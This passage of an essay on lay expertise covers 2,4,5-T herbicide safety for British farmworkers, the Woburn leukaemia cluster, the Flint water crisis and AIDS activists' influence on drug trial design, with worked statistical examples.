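New Zealand's Health Department and Medical Research Council sponsored a comparison of this kind. *2,4,5-T gets good report*, in Papers Past, gives rates of 20 birth defects per 1,000 births in the families of professional sprayers and 16 per 1,000 in those of agricultural contractors. The researchers found no significant difference in birth defects, stillbirths or miscarriages. This is better evidence than any collection of cases, and it concerned people who sprayed under ordinary conditions. It makes a large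 effect unlikely but could not rule out a small one, because reliably telling a rate of 20 from a rate of 16 would take about 17,000 births in each group.

The committee's other objection, that exposure records were missing, was correct but a little unfair. Farmworkers did not control the paperwork on a farm, and no rule specific to 2,4,5-T obliged their employers to record who had sprayed it, for how long and in what wind. The loose supervision the workers were complaining about therefore also weakened their case. Without records, neither the union nor the committee could show from British farms whether workers had absorbed a dangerous dose. The committee did have some exposure data, since its report gave details of surveys of 2,4,5-T in the air after spraying, according to Hansard. But air surveys do not measure what is absorbed through the skin, which is much of the dose for a worker with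 torn gloves.

### Recommended use and actual use

The claim "this herbicide is safe if people use it as recommended" can be true even if nobody uses it that way. To conclude that the herbicide is safe on British farms, an assessor also needs a premise about how people there use it, and that premise can be wrong even if the assessor is right about the substance.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second premise can matter. Suppose a worker who follows the instructions absorbs one unit of herbicide in a day, and a worker who sprays into the wind without gloves absorbs 20. If workers follow the instructions on 70 per cent of spraying days, the average dose is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units, nearly seven times what the assessor assumed. The other 30 per cent of days account for 6 of those units. The true numbers could have been better or worse. If the harmful dose is 1,000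 units, even the days without gloves are safe, and a committee can reasonably ignore torn gloves. The union had no measurements to show that the safety margin was too small, but it had good reason to call for them.

Walker's defence, that every chemical is dangerous if people misuse it, is partly right. No product would pass if assessors had to assume the worst conceivable user. But regulators can reasonably expect some kinds of misuse, and workers can tell them which. The forecast for the Cumbrian fells failed similarly, because it applied a model of caesium in clay to peat. AI developers can make the same mistake by relying on tests that don't match how people use their systems.

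The government's own figures soon showed that officials knew little about actual use. In its 1979 review, the committee had estimated that Britain used about three tons of 2,4,5-T a year, one each for forestry, agriculture and other purposes. In May 1980 the manufacturers' association supplied sales figures of 46, 51 and 58 tonnes for 1977, 1978 and 1979. Not everything sold in a year is used in that year, but the estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 15 to 19.

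Walker explained the error in Hansard. In the late 1960s the Forestry Commission used more than 40 tons of 2,4,5-T a year to clear derelict woodland. Its use had fallen to about one ton by 1977, but officials still assumed that 2,4,5-T was mainly a forestry chemical. Farmers had apparently started putting it on grassland, often mixed with other herbicides. The ministry's surveys covered arable land, orchards and hop gardens, but not permanent grassland. Walker said that treating weeds in patches on just 1 per cent of the permanent grassland in England and Wales would take 9 tonnes. At that rate, treating patches on a little over 5 per cent of it would account for all the missing herbicide in 1978.

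Wiggin maintained that a pesticide's safety does not depend on how much of it the country uses. This is true of the dose to one worker, but the error also concerned who was spraying. A single public body can train and equip its own foresters, whereas thousands of farms each make their own arrangements. An adviser who thought that farms together used about one ton a year would also have had less reason to take farmworkers' reports of exposure seriously.

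The correction came from the manufacturers' sales records, and no farmworker could have known the national total. But any of them could have told an official that farmers were spraying pasture with 2,4,5-T, which would have shown that the survey covered the wrong places.

Some Labour MPs wanted union representatives on the committee. Wiggin replied that he could not imagine such people being better qualified than the scientists, which did not address the suggestion that they might know something different. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) propose instead that scientists should usually go and learn the practices of experienced outsiders, since few outsiders have the time to learn the science. One of their examples is toxicologists who want to know whether spraying endangers farmworkers. They also warn that a scientist may have a superficial conversation and then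 feel entitled to speak for the whole group. Their proposal would probably have worked for 2,4,5-T, because a toxicologist who spent a week with a spraying crew could have seen the state of the gloves, though a union member on the committee might still have been needed to get the toxicologist sent.

### Bans, permits and the later evidence

The committee's December 1980 review left 2,4,5-T on the market. According to Hansard, some local authorities had already stopped their own staff from using it, and Wiggin had said that his department thought the alternatives less selective and more expensive.

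Other governments had the same animal studies and reached different decisions. Italy had banned the herbicide in 1970 and the Netherlands in 1978, while six other members of the European Economic Community allowed it, according to Hansard. Norway and Sweden also prohibited it. According to *2,4,5-T given green light* in Papers Past, New Zealand's Agricultural Chemicals Board approved it in 1980 on the same condition as the British committee, that users followed the label.

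In the United States, women living near Alsea, Oregon, reported to the EPA that they had miscarried after spraying in nearby forests. The agency compared miscarriage rates in the area with rates elsewhere and in early 1979 suspended most uses of 2,4,5-T, though not its use on rice and rangeland. The women had much the same sort of evidence as the British union but got a very different response. However, scientists at Oregon State University then found serious faults in the comparison behind the suspension. The EPA cancelled the remaining uses in 1985.

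The case against 2,4,5-T later shifted from miscarriages to cancer. A Swedish study published in 1979 found that people with soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, were about six times as likely as others to have worked with herbicides of this family or with related chlorophenols. In May 1982 David Coggon and Donald Acheson discussed the possible link in *The Lancet*, and Walker asked the committee to look again, according to Hansard. In December 1982 the committee advised that use could continue but recommended research on people who made or sprayed these herbicides, according to Hansard's *phenoxy acid herbicides*. This sensible response to an uncertain finding came more than two years after the union had asked the committee to take its members' exposure seriously.

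Later studies made the link with cancer more convincing, especially for the contaminant TCDD. In 1991 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published a study of 5,172 workers from plants whose products contained TCDD. Their cancer death rate was 15 per cent higher than expected, and 46 per cent higher among those with more than a year of exposure and at least 20 years since it began. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the family of herbicides that includes 2,4,5-T as possibly carcinogenic in 1987 and TCDD as carcinogenic to humans in 1997. These classifications concern the hazard, not the risk at a given dose. Factory workers generally had much more TCDD in their bodies than people who sprayed the finished product.

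Farmworkers' margin of safety was narrower than it looked in 1980. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable intake of 2 picograms of dioxins and similar compounds per kilogram of body weight per week. If a 70-kilogram worker got 10 grams of 2,4,5-T on his skin, containing the dioxin TCDD at the British limit of May 1980, and absorbed 1 per cent of the TCDD, he would take in about 14 picograms per kilogram, or seven weeks' tolerable intake. Under the previous limit, he could have taken in 70 weeks' worth. One such spill would matter little, because the tolerable intake is set for exposure over a lifetime, but a worker without gloves might have one every day of the spraying season.

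There is much less support for a link between 2,4,5-T and the miscarriages and birth defects that had alarmed the farmworkers. The National Academies' reviews of Agent Orange found limited evidence against a link between a father's exposure to TCDD and miscarriage, and too little evidence to judge whether a mother's exposure is linked to it.

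## Residents who traced contaminated water in Woburn and Flint

The farmworkers' union had collected reports of illness but could not show that its members fell ill more often than other people. In the 1970s, families in Woburn, Massachusetts, an industrial town of about 35,000 people near Boston, began the same way, by collecting cases of childhood leukaemia. They got further because the state counted the cases properly and Harvard statisticians helped them compare sick children with healthy ones, but the evidence that the town's water caused the disease is still incomplete. Residents of Flint, Michigan, began complaining about their water in 2014 and proved within 18 months that it was unsafe, largely because nobody doubted that lead is poisonous and because a laboratory can measure it in tap water.

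### Woburn's list of sick children

Woburn drilled well G in 1964 and well H in 1968. According to Kennedy's *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer*, people in East Woburn complained almost at once that the water smelled and tasted bad. Anne Anderson, whose son Jimmy developed leukaemia in 1972, wondered whether the water was to blame. Health officials tested the wells repeatedly and judged the water unpleasant but safe. Most people dismissed her as a distraught mother.

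In May 1979 the state closed both wells after tests found industrial solvents in them, mainly trichloroethylene, a metal degreaser used in factories, at 267 parts per billion. Anderson and a local clergyman, Bruce Young, put a notice in the newspaper asking about other children with leukaemia, and marked their homes on a map. In October Young told the mayor and the press that he had found 10 cases in one part of town over 15 years. John Truman, a Boston specialist in children's blood diseases, told the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that he had seen six cases within six blocks.

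Officials could not have produced this list themselves. Parker and Rosen (1981) noted in the state's report, *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards*, that Massachusetts had no figures on new cancer cases. When a resident had earlier asked the CDC whether Woburn's cancer rates were high, nobody had the data to answer. State investigators therefore started from Young's and Truman's lists, added records from other Boston hospitals, and had a CDC doctor verify the diagnoses.

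### Twelve cases instead of five

The investigators confirmed 12 cases of leukaemia in people aged 19 or under between 1969 and 1979. At national rates, Woburn would have had 5.3. If cases occur independently of one another, the number in a town follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* cases is

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where *m* is the expected number. With *m* = 5.3, the probabilities of 0 to 11 cases add up to about 0.992, so a town would have 12 or more by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time.

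But Massachusetts has 351 cities and towns. If each expected 5.3 cases, about three would have 12 or more by chance, and there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would. These figures are rough because real towns differ in size. People would also have noticed clusters of other diseases. Parker and Rosen's table of deaths covered 24 causes, which across 351 towns would produce about 70 counts as unusual as Woburn's by chance. Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter problem, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the bullet holes.

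The concentration of cases within Woburn is harder to attribute to chance. Six of the 12 children lived in the same census tract, one of six in the town. That was 7.5 times the expected number, according to *Childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (Cutler, Parker and colleagues, 1986). The expected number was therefore 0.8, which makes the Poisson probability of six or more cases about 1 in 5,400. If every town in the state had six tracts like this one, chance would produce an average of about 0.4 such clusters statewide, but still several across the United States, which has tens of thousands of tracts.

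Even a real excess of cases would not show what caused it. To implicate the wells, researchers needed to know whether the sick children had received more of the water than healthy children of the same age, whether they had received it before they fell ill, and whether the excess ended when the wells closed. Similar findings in other towns with the same solvents would also help.

The state's investigators interviewed the 12 families and the families of 24 healthy children, and found nothing that distinguished the two groups. The comparison was a weak test of the water hypothesis, because one of the two healthy children matched to each case lived close by and probably drank much the same water, and because nobody had measured the solvents before 1979. Parker and Rosen concluded that their findings "neither supported nor refuted" the hypothesis.

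The investigators also found 30 cases of kidney cancer against 19.4 expected. When they mapped where these patients had lived 20 years before diagnosis, the homes seemed to cluster in one area. The patients had lived there in the 1940s and 1950s, before the wells opened, so the wells cannot explain the cluster.

### A survey by residents and statisticians

Anderson and Young took their case to the Harvard School of Public Health, where the statisticians Stephen Lagakos and Marvin Zelen agreed to work with the residents' group, For a Cleaner Environment. The sociologist Phil Brown named this kind of work popular epidemiology. In *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992), he defined it as a process in which lay people gather data, and direct and marshal experts' knowledge and resources, to understand, treat and prevent a disease and remove the contaminants responsible. The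 definition assumes that a contaminant is responsible, which was the question in dispute in Woburn.

From April to September 1982, volunteers telephoned 3,257 households and asked about pregnancies, birth defects and childhood illnesses. State engineers supplied a model of the water system that estimated, month by month, how much of the water in each of five zones came from wells G and H. The statisticians used these estimates to give every child an exposure score. A child who lived for four years in a house that got half its water from the two wells would score 2.

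Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, then compared each child who developed leukaemia with other children born in the same year. They assumed that a child's rate of leukaemia was

*h* × e^(*ax*)

where *h* is the rate for an unexposed child of that age and birth year, *x* is exposure, and *a* is a number they estimated from the data. When *x* was simply 1 for any exposure and 0 for none, *a* came out at 1.11, so exposed children had e^1.11, or about three times, the rate of the others. When *x* was the cumulative score, *a* was 0.33, so each year's worth of water entirely from the wells raised the rate by about 39 per cent. The Harvard Crimson's *Tainted Water Linked to Cancer* put the result more simply in 1984: the children with leukaemia had received 21 per cent of their water from the two wells, and the comparison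 group 10 per cent.

The calculation used 17 cases, nine in exposed children and eight in unexposed children. If the threefold rate is right, about six of the nine exposed children would not have fallen ill without the water. The survey also linked the wells to some birth defects and, since 1970, to deaths around the time of birth.

### The critics

The harshest of the five comments published with the article came from Brian MacMahon, a Harvard epidemiologist. MacMahon (1986), in *Comment*, pointed out that if the water was the cause, the cumulative score should have shown a stronger link than the crude division into exposed and unexposed, but it showed a weaker one. At the exposed children's average score of 2.12, the model predicts only about twice the normal rate. Lagakos and colleagues had answered that there were too few cases to tell which measure fitted better. That is fair, but it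 also means that their elaborate model of the pipes added little.

There were so few cases that a single child could change the result. Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, calculated that the probability of so strong a link between leukaemia and the cumulative score arising by chance was 6 per cent with one particular case included and 42 per cent without it.

The researchers had also begun with a cluster already known to be in East Woburn, the area the wells mainly served. Walter Rogan of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences observed that exposure to the East Woburn post office should therefore show an association with leukaemia too. Shanna Swan and James Robins wanted a separate term in the model for living in East Woburn, to show whether children there who got more of the well water were at greater risk than their neighbours. But they thought it might not be possible to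 separate the two effects with the data, because children who had lived in East Woburn longer had generally received more of the well water.

Rogan did find the apparent rise in risk with dose persuasive, provided the engineers' model was sound. The cases after 1979 were equally hard to interpret, because the excess in East Woburn stopped after the wells closed, as expected if the water was the cause, but new cases appeared in West Woburn, which had never received the water.

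Toxicologists had reason to doubt that the doses were large enough to cause leukaemia. Swan and Robins estimated that a worker degreasing metal at the legal limit for trichloroethylene took in about 1,000 times as much as a Woburn resident who drank three litres of the water a day. Studies of such workers had found no large excess of leukaemia. But Swan and Robins added that most workers in these studies had exposures well below the legal limit, that nobody had studied children who were directly exposed, and that a foetus might be far more sensitive. The wells might also have been more contaminated before anyone tested them.

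The health survey had the same weakness as the farmworkers' dossier, because it relied on the memories of parents who might already suspect the water. (Parents' reports about the MMR vaccine later raised a similar difficulty.) Lagakos and colleagues tried to check 96 reported disorders against medical records, obtained 66 records, and confirmed 62 of the disorders. This suggests that most of the reported illnesses were real, but the check could not detect illnesses that parents forgot.

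Swan and Robins cited a study around the Stringfellow waste site in California, where two-thirds of the miscarriages and low birth weights reported in the exposed areas were errors, while none were in the comparison area. In another California study, at Fairchild, the exposed and comparison groups made errors at similar rates. Faulty recall can therefore badly distort a survey that relies on residents' reports, but it does not always do so.

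MacMahon also objected to using local volunteers as interviewers. Six of the 235 came from families of children with leukaemia, and some of those six were involved in a lawsuit over the water. The researchers showed that leaving out the six made virtually no difference, but members of the residents' group had also helped to train the others. His objection to the categories of birth defect was stronger. Of 18 cases the researchers classed as eye and ear defects, 14 did not count as congenital in the standard classification of diseases, and some were crossed eyes. The state and the CDC later found that birth defects were generally no more common in Woburn than in the 12 surrounding communities.

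The critics disagreed mainly about how to act on inconclusive evidence, and less about the facts. Swan and Robins thought it prudent to treat an uncertain link as causal until further evidence showed that the risk was trivial. They also blamed many of the survey's faults on lack of money, and noted that industry had spent heavily on criticising it but had not paid for a better one.

### The state's second study

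The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) re-examined the question with better data. By 1986 doctors had diagnosed 21 cases of childhood leukemia in Woburn, against about 5.5 expected. The study compared 19 of these children with 37 healthy ones, using an improved model of the water system and separating exposure before conception, during pregnancy and after birth. It reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of exposure among sick children with the odds among healthy ones.

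| Period of exposure | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before conception | 2.61 | 0.47 to 14.37 |
| Pregnancy | 8.33 | 0.73 to 94.67 |
| Birth to diagnosis | 1.18 | 0.28 to 5.05 |

All three intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no association. The interval for pregnancy runs from a slight protective effect to a ninety-fold increase. But the risk rose with how much of the water mothers had probably received during pregnancy, and this trend was statistically significant. The department concluded that the leukaemia was associated with mothers' potential exposure, particularly during pregnancy.

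This result supports the families' suspicion about the wells but not the Harvard explanation of it. The Harvard score added up the child's yearly exposure, starting in the year the pregnancy ended, but the state found almost no effect from exposure after birth. The state study also found a significant link between leukaemia and breastfeeding, with an odds ratio of about 10 and no clear mechanism. With 19 cases and many questions, some such links will appear by chance, and the pregnancy trend could be one of them.

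*A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002) reported that the number of cases had returned to normal after 1986, with none for eight consecutive years. At the rate of the cluster years, Woburn would have had about 10 cases in eight years, so the rate had certainly fallen. But it would be expected to fall after the wells closed whether contaminated water or chance had caused the cluster.

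Kennedy recounts in *Death and justice* that six of the families sued two companies, W.R. Grace and Beatrice Foods, in May 1982, without waiting for the science to be settled. In 1986 a jury cleared Beatrice, and Grace later settled for about $8 million without admitting that it had caused the disease. The residents were right that the water was contaminated and that there were more cases than expected. The link they drew between the two is plausible but unproven.

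### Flint changes its water

On 25 April 2014 Flint, a poor former car-making city of about 100,000 people, stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. A state-appointed emergency manager was running the city and wanted to save money. The river water was more corrosive, and the city did not add orthophosphate, which Detroit used to form a protective layer inside pipes. As a result, the water stripped rust and lead from the pipes.

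Flint residents complained of brown, foul-smelling water, rashes and hair loss. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it corroded metal parts, but the city kept telling residents it was safe to drink. In early 2015 a city test of the water in LeeAnne Walters's house found 104 parts per billion of lead, and a later one found 397. Federal rules require action if more than a tenth of sampled homes exceed 15 parts per billion. Walters read city documents, concluded that the city was not controlling corrosion, and contacted Miguel Del Toral, a water expert at the EPA. In June Del Toral described the problem in an internal memo, which a journalist soon obtained.

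Walters also sent samples to Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech. He had investigated lead in Washington, DC's water a decade earlier, as he recalls in *The Water Crisis in Flint, Michigan* (Edwards, 2018). In August 2015 his team sent 300 test kits to Flint, and Walters and other residents distributed them and collected the bottles. Each household filled one bottle after the water had stood in the pipes for at least six hours, and two more after running the tap. By early September the team had results from 252 homes. A tenth of the homes had at least 25 parts per billion of lead in the first bottle.

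The city's own figure for the first half of 2015 was 11. State officials had thrown out two high readings, including the one from Walters's house, that would have put the city over the limit. Worried households may have been more likely to join the residents' survey, which would raise its figure. But the city was supposed to sample the homes most likely to have lead pipes, so its figure should have been higher than the residents'.

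On 15 September the residents held a press conference. Flintwaterstudy's *Part V*, which Edwards's team wrote, says that residents and the journalist Curt Guyette had asked Edwards and his colleague Siddhartha Roy to attend.

### Lead in children's blood

Lead in the tap water meant that children could be swallowing it, so Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, looked for it in their blood. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water Crisis* (Hanna-Attisha et al., 2016) used a hospital laboratory's records for children under five to compare January to September 2013, before the switch, with the same months of 2015. It used the same months because children's blood lead normally rises in summer. Children outside the city, whose water had not changed, were the comparison group.

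| Children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Flint, all areas | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Flint, areas with the most lead in the water | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Outside Flint | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The sample included 736 Flint children in 2013 and 737 in 2015, so the doubling was from about 18 children to about 36. An increase of this size would be unlikely to happen by chance, and the change outside the city was not statistically significant. The increase was largest where the residents' survey had found the most lead, which neither chance nor a change in house paint would explain. Hanna-Attisha announced the figures on 24 September 2015. State officials disputed them for about a week and then accepted them.

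Gómez and colleagues (2018) found in *Blood Lead Levels of Children in Flint, Michigan* that the average lead level in young children's blood rose from 1.19 to 1.30 micrograms per decilitre after the switch in water supply. In 2006, years before the switch, 11.8 per cent of children had levels above 5 micrograms. The average child was therefore harmed less than many news reports implied. But babies fed on formula made with tap water drink the most for their weight, and doctors seldom test children before their first birthday, so blood tests probably missed some of the worst exposure.

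Flint returned to Detroit water on 16 October 2015. Some early accounts credited Edwards. Physics Today's *Flint water crisis highlights problems in government science agencies* (2016), for example, passed on the view that it had taken a professor from Virginia Tech to expose the problem. *Organizing Under Austerity* describes a longer chain of events in which residents' organising brought in researchers, the researchers' evidence made the residents' claims credible, and a local foundation then gave a large sum towards the switch.

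### Legionnaires' disease and the limits of a translator

Flint's water was also linked to an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that people get by breathing in droplets of water containing *Legionella* bacteria. Between June 2014 and late 2015 about 90 people in the surrounding county caught it, and 12 of them died. The county had normally recorded no more than about a dozen cases a year. Rusting pipes use up the chlorine that kills the bacteria. *Assessment of the Legionnaires' disease outbreak in Flint, Michigan* (Zahran et al., 2018) attributed about 80 per cent of the cases in the city to the change of water, although the state health department disputed the work. County officials had suspected a link by March 2015, but the governor did not tell the public about the outbreak until January 2016.

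Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, has used this episode to argue against virtual diversity, the proposal that scientists go and learn from experienced outsiders. In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) quote her as calling Edwards "exactly the type of translator" they envision and crediting him with getting Flint's water supply switched back. They report that she also argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease, and that virtual diversity must therefore fail.

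They reply that Edwards was not the translator they had in mind, because a more complete one would have dealt with all the residents' complaints in some way. In their view, he solved one part of the problem and showed, at least in principle, how someone could address the rest. They also question whether Parthasarathy knew enough of the science to tell local experts from people who only had a stake in the outcome.

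Legionnaires' disease is a poor example for Parthasarathy's argument. Residents knew their water was bad, but the county and state held the case counts that revealed the outbreak, so an outsider could not have learned of it just by listening to residents. Edwards's group also tested Flint homes and small businesses for *Legionella* in August 2015, and in October it found high levels in large buildings, including a hospital.

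Flint residents reported rashes from the start, but the rashes received far less scientific attention than lead. In 2016 federal investigators had dermatologists examine 122 people with rashes and judged that about 80 per cent of the rashes could be related to the water. By then the city had returned to its earlier water supply, and nobody could establish the cause.

The reply from Collins and colleagues also has a weakness, because no case could count against their proposal if anyone who misses part of the problem was never a proper translator. But Parthasarathy cannot show from one partial success that translation must fail. In Flint, a specialist's interests largely determined which complaint got 300 test kits. A second scientist with different training, or residents with some say over the testing budget, might have got the rashes examined while the river water was still in the pipes.

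Edwards later fell out with some of the residents and activists he had worked with. Flintwaterstudy (2018) described a few of them as "dedicated adversaries", and that year he sued three critics, including a Flint resident, for defamation. A judge dismissed the suit in 2019. The dispute made it harder for residents to know whom to believe when the water improved. State tests in the second half of 2016 put lead at 12 parts per billion, below the federal limit, and Edwards told residents that their water was now much like that of other old cities, but many kept drinking bottled water.

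## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

Unlike Flint's residents, who needed an engineer from another state before officials would believe them, Americans with AIDS and their friends learned enough virology and statistics in the late 1980s to argue with the scientists directly. By 1990 they had seats on the committees that ran the government's drug trials. They disagreed with the scientists about how to find out whether a drug did more good than harm, not about whether AIDS killed. The activists knew better than many researchers how desperate patients behave in a trial, and this knowledge improved the trials. They also pressed for faster drug approval, though some later decided that approval had become too easy.

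### One drug and strict trials

Doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981. HIV, the virus that causes it, destroys CD4 cells, which are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. A healthy adult has roughly 500 to 1,500 of them per microlitre of blood. Once the count falls below about 200, infections that a healthy body would suppress can kill. The most common life-threatening one of these infections was *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, or PCP.

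The first drugs people hoped would stop HIV failed. In 1985 the film star Rock Hudson travelled to France for the drug HPA-23, and American patients asked why they could not have it. Further use did not confirm its early promise. Researchers also tried suramin, an old treatment for sleeping sickness, but it caused severe side effects and at least two deaths. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* (1993) noted that both episodes seemed to vindicate careful testing.

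In early 1986 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began a trial of AZT (zidovudine). It randomly assigned patients to AZT or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The company stopped the trial in September 1986, when 19 of the 137 patients on the placebo had died and only one of the 145 on AZT. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in March 1987. Patients had been in the trial for only about four months on average, so nobody knew how long the benefit would last. AZT remained the only approved drug against HIV itself until October 1991.

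Researchers wanted later trials to be at least as rigorous. Since 1962 American law had required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a randomised trial was the accepted proof. Officials had also strengthened protections for research subjects after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left about 400 Black men with syphilis untreated. These rules were based on the view that taking part in an experiment was a sacrifice. But for people with a fatal disease that had only one approved drug, a trial was often the only chance of treatment.

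Many people with AIDS could not get into drug trials. A trial's protocol, its written rules, typically excluded people whose laboratory results fell outside a set range, or who were taking, or had taken, other medicines. People with advanced AIDS often had several infections at once, and it was not unusual for them to take ten or more medicines. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from an infection of the retina and wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. The researchers turned him down because he had already tried another drug for the infection. Shortly before he died in 1989, he said that his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial.

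### How the activists became credible

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, organised the best-known protests. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and a similar number at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. The protests got officials' attention but were no use for criticising a trial protocol. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein asked how activists without scientific training persuaded researchers to take their technical arguments seriously. He drew on interviews with both sides, and gave a longer account in *Impure Science* (1996).

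The activists began by learning the technical language. Mark Harrington, a leader of the treatment committee of ACT UP in New York, was a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers on one drug about ten times before it made sense to her. Activists often started with a particular trial protocol and worked back to the biology behind it, with help from some doctors and scientists in the movement.

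The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but said Harrington later became a sophisticated contributor. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government institute responsible for the trials, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists. Their praise is credible because they were also willing to say when activists were wrong. In Collins and Evans's terms, the best activists had acquired interactional expertise.

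The activists also had leverage over researchers, because a trial needs volunteers who join it and keep to the protocol, and activists could claim to say what patients would accept. The Cumbrian farmers and the British farmworkers had no such leverage, since scientists could work without them. But activists and patients were not the same people. Michelle Roland, a former activist who was training as a doctor, told Epstein that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. A gay researcher complained that he had as good a claim to speak for gay men as the activists did.

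Activists could often make both a moral and a scientific argument for the same change. Early trials enrolled mostly white, middle-class men. Activists argued that it was unfair to deny women, drug users and ethnic minorities access to experimental drugs, and that results from such a narrow group might not apply to everyone who would take the drugs. Some statisticians agreed.

The scientific part of this argument is weaker than it looks unless a trial enrols enough people from each group. Suppose 100 of a trial's 1,000 participants are women, and the drug cuts the risk of some illness from 30 to 20 per cent. If 50 of the women took the drug and 50 took a placebo, researchers would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the benefit in women alone. Including women would still be fairer, and it could reveal a large difference between the sexes.

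### Clean trials and realistic trials

The activists had most influence where scientists already disagreed. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and authority on clinical trials, described two views of what a trial is for. Researchers with the "fastidious" view want similar patients, few complications and a clear answer about the drug. Those with the "pragmatic" view want a trial to resemble ordinary care, which is messier, so that the result helps doctors choose a treatment. A Yale ethicist described the distinction in a 1986 book, and John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, passed it on to his readers in 1988.

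Suppose that 40 per cent of a group of patients would get PCP within a year if they took nothing, and that a new drug halves this to 20 per cent. A trial that admits only people on no other medicine would need about 80 in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. But suppose three-quarters of patients already take another preventive medicine, which has reduced their risk to 20 per cent, and the new drug lowers it only to 15 per cent. In a trial open to everyone, 25 per cent of the comparison group and about 16 per cent of the treated group would get PCP, so the researchers would need about 330 people in each group. The strict trial is cheaper and measures the drug's effect in people taking nothing else, while the open trial measures how much difference the drug would make among the patients doctors see.

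The strict trial loses much of its advantage if patients break the rules, and activists knew that they did. Some patients lied about their medical history to get into trials, and others secretly took forbidden medicines. Patients could buy unapproved drugs from buyers' clubs, which imported them semi-legally. If half of the people on placebo in the strict trial secretly took the new drug, the placebo group's risk would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. With 80 people in each group, the chance of detecting the benefit would drop from about 80 per cent to about 30, and researchers might discard a drug that worked.

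This was the same kind of knowledge that the British farmworkers had about torn gloves and spraying in the wind. The protocol was designed on the assumption that patients would follow it, and the activists knew when they wouldn't. Researchers could do more with this knowledge than the pesticides committee did with the farmworkers' reports, because they could redesign a trial to give patients less reason to cheat.

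The activists didn't invent the remedies, since statisticians who had moved to AIDS from cancer research were already used to broad entry rules. Epstein acknowledged that the activists' victories depended heavily on allies like these. A pragmatic trial could also be rigorous, because it still assigned treatments at random, which protects the comparison from bias. Some activists attacked "clean data" as if rigour itself were the problem, and James wrote in 1989 that people often appealed to good science when they lacked a good case. He and others never fully described the kind of science they wanted instead.

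### What changed between 1987 and 1992

In 1987 the FDA issued rules that let people with severe or immediately life-threatening diseases get an experimental drug before approval if they had no licensed alternative. Activists had pressed for this, and the Reagan administration, which favoured deregulation, was sympathetic.

That year the Community Consortium, a group of practising doctors in San Francisco, also began a trial of pentamidine, a drug against PCP that patients inhaled as a mist. They randomly assigned 408 people at 12 treatment centres to one of three doses. After 18 months, eight people on the highest dose had caught PCP while on treatment, compared with 22 on the lowest. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, so the drug must have had some effect, but without a placebo group the trial could not show exactly how much better it was than no treatment.

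The FDA allowed wider distribution of the AIDS pneumonia drug in February 1989 and granted full approval on 15 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Approves Sales of AIDS Pneumonia Drug* (1989), it was the first new drug approved based on a trial run largely by practising physicians. The trial showed that careful research could take place outside university hospitals, with doctors whom patients trusted, but it is weaker evidence for lay expertise because doctors ran it.

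Activists also wanted a "parallel track" that would give a drug to patients who could not join its trial, while the trial was under way. In the summer of 1989 Fauci supported the idea, and the White House authorised such a programme for ddI, a drug similar to AZT, without the usual consultation with scientists. The programme began before the main ddI trial. Thousands of people enrolled in it within months, while the trial recruited far fewer than its organisers had planned, partly because its entry rules excluded many of the sickest patients. Officials had also made no arrangements to learn from the patients outside the trial, for instance by randomly assigning them to different doses and recording who fell ill.

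At the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, ACT UP circulated a detailed critique of the government's trials. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician at Fauci's institute, saw merit in some of the activists' designs. She organised a conference on trial design that November and set up a working group where statisticians, doctors, activists and patients could discuss new designs. The same month, several activists turned up uninvited at a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network of researchers who ran the government's trials. In July 1990 Fauci announced that activists would have representatives on all the network's committees. A group of 24 community members eventually held two seats on its executive committee and at least one on each of the core committees.

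Harrington joined the committee that dealt with infections such as PCP. In *The Crisis in AIDS Research*, a 1993 report that his organisation later put online, Harrington (2012) recalled the committee's debates as "full and frank" and noted that pressure from activists and Congress had only just brought it adequate funds. The activists therefore influenced which questions researchers studied as well as how they studied them. According to Epstein, trial organisers also broadened entry rules and let more participants take other medicines.

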